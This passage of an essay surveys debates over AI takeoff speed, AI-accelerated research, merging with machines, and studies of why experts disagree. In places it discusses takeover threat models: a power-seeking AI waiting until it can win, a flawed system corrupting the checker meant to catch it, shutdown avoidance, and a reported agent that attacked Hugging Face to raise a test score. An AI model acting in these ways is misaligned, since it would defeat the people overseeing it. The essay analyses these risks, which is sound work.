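But the shape of the curve depends on the units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is an exponential if you count hours and a straight line if you count doublings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Earlier progress looked faster partly because it crossed this easier range.

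Uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks affects the doubling time much less than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical, by about as much as people differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

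Even a smooth trend can surprise the people who watch it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A few weeks later a new model scored about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The uncertainty range for that score was 5.3 to 66 hours, so in March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, couldn't be sure whether progress had jumped or followed its earlier trend. By November the record was 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, close to the original guess.

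Horizons for everyday work are probably much shorter. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs don't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

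### The speed-up at Anthropic

Time horizons measure what models can do, but the growth model is about whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. METR's staff examined this directly by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

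By one estimate, scores on Anthropic's main index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI still couldn't make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life".

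Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it didn't want to help other developers go faster. In Hanson's terms, it was preventing a leak, and a local takeoff would become more likely if every leading developer did this successfully.

The data may even contain a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. If that is what happened, progress became slightly less smooth just as it sped up.

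Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out roughly as follows:

1. Ability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
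2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today must be higher, maybe 10 times.

Anthropic's employees informally reported a figure of about 12 times. Cotra finds this alarming because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. But the same arithmetic shows how much of the extra labour fails to speed up progress. If algorithms had to improve three times as fast to double the original pace of overall progress, they would have to improve seven times as fast to quadruple it, which would take about 49 times the labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

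Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the speed-up that some economists were wrong to think a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from making much difference. He thinks the shortage could still matter later, and that an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he says, automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, and "we can't handle that". In terms of the growth model, people would run out of time even if *r* were at most 1.

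People also take time to react. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, during which a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by about 60%.

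### One decisive transition

Suppose progress turned out to be smooth and fairly slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers face a gap between *before*, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and *after*, when it isn't. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Before some point, no AI could overpower humanity, so people survive its failures and can learn from them.
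2. After that point, an AI could overpower humanity, and nobody would get to learn from its failure.
3. So engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.
4. The two situations differ in the respect that matters most, because an AI that wants power has no reason to reach for it until it can win.
5. Therefore, the methods have to work the first time in a situation where nobody has tested them.

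They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground for years, but if a valve sticks in space, they can't send anybody to fix it, no matter how slowly the rocket left the ground.

Whether or not progress is smooth, this argument assumes that there is a point of no return and that conditions after it won't resemble those before it. Optimists can dispute both assumptions. If the takeoff is widespread, an AI strong enough to overpower the world of 2026 will face a later world defended by AIs nearly as strong. The chance of a successful takeover might then rise slowly over many years, with no clear before and after. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months would also risk losing its chance by waiting until it is sure of winning. Some AIs would probably try too early and fail, giving everyone a warning.

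The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't wait, and people caught it. But it was trying to get a better score on a test, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a patient AI would act. Defence by other AIs also works only if those AIs are on our side, which is part of what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

Other people who expect gradual change fear a catastrophe without any decisive moment. Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff made the idea respectable, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. He had earlier described a future where people hand more and more decisions to machines that pursue measurable targets, until people can no longer control the direction of society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that companies and governments treat people well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.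 If AI slowly takes over all these roles, people could lose their influence even if no machine plots against them. Such a slow process might be harder to stop because no single step would look like an emergency.

Smoothness by itself doesn't divide optimists from pessimists. Yudkowsky could accept that progress will be smooth without changing his forecast. Goertzel already expects a fast takeoff, so he could accept having much less time and still keep his. Speed matters more to people in the middle, such as Davidson, who think the problem can be solved but not quickly. The premise that most clearly divides the two sides is that weak AIs will resemble stronger ones closely enough for lessons to carry over. Yudkowsky has granted that his worry would be needless if this were true. An optimist who stopped believing it would have to rely entirely on superintelligence being kind by nature or on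 merging with it.

### Using each generation to correct the next

The optimists' best answer is that AI can advance from weak systems to superintelligence in small steps. Sam Altman argued in a 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from experience. On this view, people can also test each model, fix the problems they find, and then use it to examine a successor that is only slightly stronger, so they have better tools at every step.

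Taking more steps creates more chances to miss a dangerous flaw. Suppose each check has a 95% chance of catching such a flaw, and a single miss leads to catastrophe. The chance of catching every flaw is about 81% over four large steps, the number Forethought's software loop allows, but about 36% over twenty small ones. Smaller steps are therefore safer only if they make each check much more reliable. With twenty steps, each check would need a success rate of about 99% to bring the overall chance back to 81%. An optimist can reasonably reply that missed flaws needn't be fatal, because a later and better checker may find them. That holds as long as the flawed system hasn't already corrupted the checker.

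The answer also depends on AI being good at checking. METR tried something close to this in its November update, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern is bad for the staircase. The skills that speed up AI research are growing fastest because computers can check the results, while the kind of judgement needed to decide whether a clever machine is trustworthy lags behind.

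Safety research may not lag for long. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and a researcher who gets ten times as much done could spend the extra time on safety. People outside Anthropic don't know how much of that time its researchers spend on safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

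## Whether merging with machines would protect people

In Kurzweil's plan, people will be part of a superintelligence, so nobody has to check it from outside. He told Fortune (2013) that in the 2030s computers the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it to the cloud. According to TWiT, he thinks people will merge with AI instead of competing with it, and admits that most AI experts disagree.

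Elon Musk worries that people exchange information with machines too slowly. He co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and explained its purpose in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024). He said that if AIs communicate at trillions of bits per second while we manage a few, even a friendly AI will find us as dull as trees. He wants a faster connection so that humans and AI can live in symbiosis.

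Altman, in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017, argued from conflict. If two species both want to dominate the planet, they will fight, so he thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise we might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.)

All three make roughly the same argument:

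1. A superintelligence separate from us might want things that conflict with what we want, and it would win.
2. If people join their minds with AI, the superintelligence will be us, or at least partly us.
3. We wouldn't destroy ourselves.
4. So merging would protect us.

Merging with machines would protect people only if it happened before a separate AI could overpower everyone. The human part of the merged mind would also have to remain in charge, and its values would have to survive the change. A merger that failed to meet any of these conditions wouldn't keep humanity safe, though it might still be very good for the people who tried it.

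### Whether it would arrive in time

Kurzweil's own dates are a problem for his plan to merge with machines. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and brain–cloud links in the 2030s, a gap of one to ten years. Goertzel, another optimist, expects AI to go far beyond human level within a year of reaching it. The gap may also be growing, because Kurzweil told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but kept his 2045 date for the singularity.

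Altman's dates have the same problem. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but mentioned high-bandwidth brain interfaces only as a possible discovery by about 2035. He suggests solving alignment first and then giving people wide access to superintelligence. The merge "happens slowly" alongside these steps, so he no longer seems to rely on it for protection.

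Today's implants are medical devices for people with severe disabilities. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first one in January 2024. *The Merge*, a profile by the journalist Vance for LIFE magazine, describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Later that year, Musk hoped to have ten participants by December. Neuralink had 21 by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November.

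That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study meant to provide the evidence a company needs to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant is still experimental and that the company hasn't announced how many people will take part or for how long. Musk had promised mass production and almost entirely automated surgery during 2026, Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'* reported. Thirty-odd participants in nearly three years is good progress for a new kind of brain surgery, but it is still far from merging humanity with machines.

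Altman has co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026) describes the company's plan to give neurons proteins that make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while electrodes reach only a few millimetres. Merge Labs hasn't explained how it would get the proteins into neurons. Gene therapy is the most likely way, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said he became obsessed with the idea while thinking that AGI might come very soon. He also said that no existing approach was on the path to what they need and that theirs would probably take many years.

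Optimists can answer that AI will speed up this work. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) expects it to accelerate research in neuroscience, bioengineering and device design, and Kurzweil's blood-cell computers would probably need such help. But if only a superintelligence can design the link, people will have to trust that superintelligence before they connect their brains to it. The merger would then come after the most dangerous period, and something else would have to protect people until then.

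They can also say that the merger has already begun. Kurzweil calls our existing tools "brain extenders", Musk says that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg, and Altman thought in 2017 that the merge had begun a few years earlier. If phones count, the merger has arrived in time, but it's hard to see how a phone would protect its owner from a hostile superintelligence.

### How much a faster connection would help

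Musk's case assumes that we have far more to communicate than we can say or type. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give reasons to doubt this. They estimated how much information people handle in various tasks from the number of possible actions a person chooses among in a given time. An expert typist writes about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

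People seem to process information slowly even when their fingers aren't involved. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means storing about 65 bits. A recent record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, before making any moves. Some activities are faster, but nearly everything Zheng and Meister looked at falls between 5 and 50 bits per second, while our senses take in about a billion bits per second.

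Here is how these rates compare with those of brain interfaces and a language model:

| Channel | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 | English text |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Spoken language |
| Typing through a brain implant | About 2 | English text |
| Neuralink's fastest participants | Over 10 | Choices made with a cursor |
| Paradromics' implant | Over 200 | Tones that a sheep heard |
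| One language model | About 400 | English text |

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reported that the implant typist, who was paralysed, wrote 22 words a minute with few errors. Neuralink's figure is impressive too, since able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second. The Paradromics figure comes from a 2025 test, described in the company's *Think Fast*, in which researchers played tones to sheep and worked out from the animals' brain activity which tones they had heard. Unlike the other two figures, it measures only how much the device can read from a brain, because the sheep weren't trying to express anything. Paradromics puts the implants of another rival, Synchron, which sit inside a blood vessel, at only 1 or 2 bits per second.

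The figure for the language model assumes that it writes 100 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model. That is about 40 times as fast as the typist, far less than Musk's trillions. But a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once, which it can't do with a typist.

Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in five years. A typist would take nearly 28 hours to produce a million bits, so a link that fast would be idle almost all the time if it carried only a typist's output. Musk partly concedes this, since he expects people with faster connections to become "far more verbose", as computer programs did when memory got cheap.

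In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why reading more of the brain needn't make a person more expressive. Extra electrodes can reduce errors and detect a word before the person says it. But the brain prepares many words that the person then rejects, so somebody still has to select and confirm the right one. Jiang accepts that a faster stream of thought might exist inside us, since all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Even Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, grants that the estimated speed of human thought undermines the hope of transcendence through brain interfaces. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he suggests that if we want to replace some part of ourselves, "the best candidate" may be our thinking. He still defends fast interfaces because people want to see and move, and a few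 bits per second can't give them that experience.

Bostrom had raised similar doubts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Our eyes already send the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting that data. A cable into the cortex wouldn't help much if the slow part is making sense of it. People also couldn't simply download one another's knowledge, because each brain stores its ideas in its own way. He thought healthy people could get most of the benefits from devices outside their bodies, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

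Kurzweil has a better reply to this than Musk does. Musk wants a faster connection to the brain we have, while Kurzweil wants to add layers of artificial cortex in the cloud, which he thinks would remove the limit that the size of our skulls puts on our intelligence. Measurements of ordinary brains can't rule this out. But no implant today adds any capacity for thought, and a person might need years to learn to use the new layers, as children do with the cortex they are born with.

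Even if merging worked, Yudkowsky's comparison of a merged person to a horse in a robotic exoskeleton would apply. The exoskeleton might make the horse much faster, but engineers who only wanted speed would leave out the horse. Likewise, a company that only wanted intelligence could leave out the human. Merged people would then have to compete with machines that had no slow biological part, unless everyone agreed not to build them.

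A digital copy of a human brain would avoid this problem because it would have no biological part. Bostrom took such copies more seriously than brain interfaces, but he feared that scientists who only partly understood the brain would first build a new kind of AI that used some of the brain's methods without having any person's values.

### Who would be in charge

A slow mind can direct a fast one. A taxi passenger gives the driver an address, which is only a few dozen bits, and the driver makes thousands of small decisions to get there. Musk similarly argues that the brain's cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, which supplies basic drives such as hunger and lust, yet spends most of its effort trying to keep the limbic system satisfied. He suggests that AI could be a third layer that serves the other two, with humans as its "source of will".

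A faster connection between our brains and an AI would help us only if the AI did what we asked. The cortex serves our drives because it evolved with them in one body, and neither could survive alone. AI hasn't evolved with us, so its makers would have to train it to serve us, which is the alignment problem. If they succeed, we would be fairly safe from the AI without a merger. Merging with an AI they had failed to align might make things worse, because a device that can stimulate the brain could give a hostile AI a way to change what we want.

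OpenAI's plans for interfaces depend on this kind of trust. Its statement on Merge Labs says the interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The noisier the signal, the more the AI has to guess what the person meant. If the AI's goals were slightly wrong, its guesses might be wrong too, and the person might not notice.

Kurzweil told WNYC Studios that the non-biological part of our intelligence will come to predominate. If people become a million times more intelligent by 2045, as he expects, and their brains stay as they are, the biological part will supply one millionth of the total. Musk could reply that the limbic system doesn't need to be intelligent to direct what people do. But Altman wrote in his essay that our phones tell us what to do and when, and that he got extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.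 If this was the start of the merge, people were already struggling to stay in control.

### Whether human values would survive

Merging does have one advantage over building a mind from scratch, because it starts with a person who already has human values, including those nobody could write down. Yudkowsky's machine is dangerous because its makers left out boredom, which a person who connects to the cloud already has.

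Even if merging protected people at first, the protection might not last, because a mind that was nearly all machine might come to care about very different things. Neuralink's participants provide little evidence on whether this would happen, because their implants read the brain's signals for movement and add nothing to the parts involved in deciding what is worth doing.

Optimists can point out that people change anyway. At sixty, people want few of the things they wanted at six, but nobody thinks growing up destroyed the child. If people merged in small steps and could stop at any time, they might change only in ways they approved of. This is reasonable, but we know roughly how growing up turns out because billions of people have done it, while nobody has ever added a new layer to their cortex. Small steps can also add up to a bad result. A merged worker might switch off boredom to get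 through a dull week and then, no longer able to feel bored, see no reason to switch it back on.

Merging also leaves open whose values would survive. Altman wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but connecting people to AI doesn't make them care about each other. A cruel person made a million times more intelligent could be as dangerous as a badly trained machine, and the first people to merge might have nobody strong enough to restrain them.

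### Pessimists who want smarter people

Horgan once asked Yudkowsky whether he had a chance of becoming a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky objected only to the word "cyborg". "I don't want to be a cyborg," he said, and asked why Horgan had added that detail.

He considers making people smarter one of the more promising ways to avoid the danger from AI. He told Patel in 2023 that if humanity managed to halt AI, it should use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, has surveyed methods of enhancing intelligence and now promotes genetic ones.

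Genetic methods are slow. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that parents who chose the most promising of ten embryos could raise their child's IQ by about 11.5 points on average. But a child selected this way and born in 2028 would not turn twenty until 2048, three years after the date Kurzweil predicts for the singularity. Without a halt to AI, the pessimists' version of enhancement would therefore arrive later than the optimists' merger, which is one reason the pessimists want a halt first.

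Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* assumes the opposite, that people won't accept the surveillance and coercion needed to limit AI, and concludes that humans will need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. Both sides want to enhance people, but pessimists think enhancement could help us solve the problem if we stop AI first, while Kurzweil thinks it will make stopping unnecessary.

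### Whether our successors would be us

Some people would be content if machines replaced us. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants and would eventually go their own way while we faded out like elderly parents. He also imagined how a person might join them. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of your brain and writes a program that does the same job. You press a button to compare the two, and if you can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end your skull is empty, but in Moravec's view you are still there, because what matters is the pattern, not the material.

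Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defended succession in a 2025 conversation with Patel. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody speaks for all of humanity or can make it act as one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain the most resources and power.
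5. So power will inevitably pass to AIs or to people whom AI has enhanced.

Sutton thinks we can choose to see these successors as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

Pessimists roughly accept most of these steps, but want to make the first one false by getting governments to agree on a ban. Sutton's conclusion that succession is inevitable also doesn't show that it would be good, since everyone's death is inevitable and we still try to postpone it.

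Critics of Altman object to any future in which machines replace us. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome he considers good would mean human extinction. The Nation (2026) contrasts his recent promise to build tools that "augment and elevate people" with his earlier talk of designing our own descendants.

*Homo sapiens* could disappear without anybody dying, if everyone freely chose to become something new and kept their memories and loves. (People who reject Moravec's view of identity would say that everybody had died and left a copy.) It could also go extinct in the ordinary sense, if machines killed us and carried on alone. Altman presents these as alternatives in his essay, since he wanted a successful merge so that we wouldn't be a mere bootloader.

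Pessimists can accept successors that aren't biological. Yudkowsky wouldn't mind successors very unlike us, but he objects to Sutton's kind of succession because he doubts that those successors would have anything worth passing on. A child gets values from its parents through shared genes and years of upbringing, whereas an AI that escaped its makers' control might want nothing that we or it would find beautiful, funny or sad. Bostrom also worried that the successors might not be conscious, and compared such a civilization to a Disneyland with no children.

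Moravec and Sutton could be right that some artificial descendants would be worthy of us. But to show that such descendants would make up for our loss, they would still have to explain why the ones we are likely to build would be worthy. Even the best descendants wouldn't help the eight billion people alive now if those people had to die to make room. The measure in Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only the years that existing people get to live, so by that measure such a future would be a total loss, however happy its inhabitants were.

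## What surveys and structured debates show about the causes of disagreement

Moravec, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have each spent decades thinking about machines that might replace us, so their reasons may not be typical. Their arguments show which premises could divide optimists from pessimists, and researchers have tried to find out which premises actually do by analysing interviews, organising long debates and surveying experts.

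Researchers usually sort people by how worried they are about AI, which puts Kurzweil in the same group as people who doubt AI forecasts. A study may correctly find that the worried and unworried groups disagree about dates, but that wouldn't explain why Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree.

### Arguments from a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed nearly eight years of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared their work and made the final decision.

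The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or does something comparably bad and permanent. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same guest. Of the other 9,182 pairs, 7,526 (82%) conflicted, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both. The share was only 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships.

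For each conflicting pair, the models then looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two guests. Guests state far more facts than forecasts, so facts have more chances to clash. The table allows for this by comparing each kind of premise's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the paired arguments:

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
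|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI better also makes it easier to control | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test isn't science | About 5.5% | About 4% |

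Guests clashed over causes and forecasts much more often than we would expect by chance, and less often over facts and values. So caring less about extinction mostly doesn't explain why the optimists among them were calm. A dispute over Sutton's suggestion that we could be proud of our artificial successors would be about values, a kind of disagreement that seems to be less common.

One pair matches a premise from earlier sections closely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that people can manage the risks of AI as it develops, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence forever is impossible. The models found seven disagreements between them, of which three were roots:

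1. Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
2. Could good AIs contain the ones that go wrong?
3. People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that history apply to a disaster that nobody survives?

All three concern whether people will be able to correct mistakes, and the other four disagreements followed from the question about gradual growth.

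Other optimists on the podcast were sceptical of forecasts of superintelligence. Ten of the optimistic arguments, each from a different guest, relied on there being no credible near-term path to it. Only six relied on the claim that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas human drives came from evolution. The roboticist Sergey Levine remarked that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI that is too capable. The models classified this remark as optimistic, but someone could believe it about current AI and still expect a catastrophe in 2040.

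The optimists' reasons were also more varied. Koçak and colleagues sorted the causal arguments into 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones, although the pessimists had more conclusions. This fits the idea that pessimists mostly share one argument, while optimists have several separate reasons not to worry.

The percentages are less certain than thousands of pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only 193 conclusions. When Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, the excess of causal disagreements could have been from 6 to 17 percentage points. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check didn't cover the later judgement about which disagreements were roots. People also don't always give their real reasons on a podcast.

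### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to argue about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project at length. They also wrote a journal article about it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

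Eleven of the participants were safety researchers and other specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended or approved them. The other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%. The institute called them sceptics, but I will call them *risk sceptics*, because someone can doubt the danger without doubting the forecast.

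The participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median risk sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Here is how much difference it made to their median forecasts:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Risk sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the concerned group's small drop had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed either, since each could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

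Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main drivers of the long-term disagreement:

1. How long it will take AI to get far beyond human ability in every relevant field.
2. How often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction.
3. Whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.
4. How well society will respond to the dangers.

Optimists and pessimists dispute the question about goals, and the question about society's response is part of their dispute over correcting mistakes. The other two questions, about when superintelligence will arrive and how much power it will have, concern the forecast they share.

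Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they also disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For the risk sceptics, it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned participants, it was the claim that we could go on living alongside something much smarter than us.

### How much a crux is worth

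The participants looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. An event that would change everyone's mind makes a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much closer each answer would bring two people's views, weighted by how likely that answer was.

The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wouldn't have counted, because OpenAI was able to shut it down. Here is the calculation for a typical pair, a risk sceptic whom the report calls Blake and a concerned participant whom it calls Yael:

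| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining their odds gives about 22%. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points. That is about one point less than before, or roughly 5% of the disagreement. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%.)

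A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. Learning the answer would bring them closer on average only because evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would reassure Yael a little.

The cruxes are so weak partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because otherwise their estimate should already be higher. So a crux's low value doesn't mean that the participants were stubborn.

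Other answers showed whom the participants trusted. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Christiano, would halve their estimates of the danger by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine risk sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. The most informative question for the risk sceptics was whether *superforecasters* would change their minds.

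This is some evidence for the suspicion that something other than arguments sustains people's views. But Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a more charitable explanation. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would change yours too.

### Whether the risk sceptics were optimists

Both the risk sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to have much less effect. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is also 2045, so the concerned group was much closer to his forecast than the sceptics were.

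Their economic forecasts were just as far apart. The concerned group put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 at 43%, while the risk sceptics put it at 2%. The range of individual forecasts in one group didn't overlap with the range in the other.

Much of the apparent disagreement about danger was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the risk sceptics' was 30%. The concerned participants put nearly all of this risk before 2100, while the risk sceptics spread it over the centuries.

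Some of the disagreement would remain even if the risk sceptics accepted the forecast. One of them, called Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek our extinction at 15%, and thought a few of the others would find this high. Many pessimists would consider that estimate far too low. Some risk sceptics expected AI to stay under human control or to share our values, and some expected people and AI to merge gradually, a view similar to Kurzweil's.

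Answers to the growth question also give some evidence of how people would judge the risk if part of the forecast came true. Five of the eleven risk sceptics thought very fast growth would be a sign of higher risk, two thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. The concerned group also split, five to six. Some participants reasoned that such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and others that it would show people could control it.

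The institute chose only 22 participants, and chose them because they disagreed, so these medians don't describe experts in general. They also date from 2023. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament didn't expect AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2035, but it did so in 2025. A risk sceptic who was unworried because they expected slow progress might give a different number today.

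### Tools and agents

According to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. To find out why experts differ so much, Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters:

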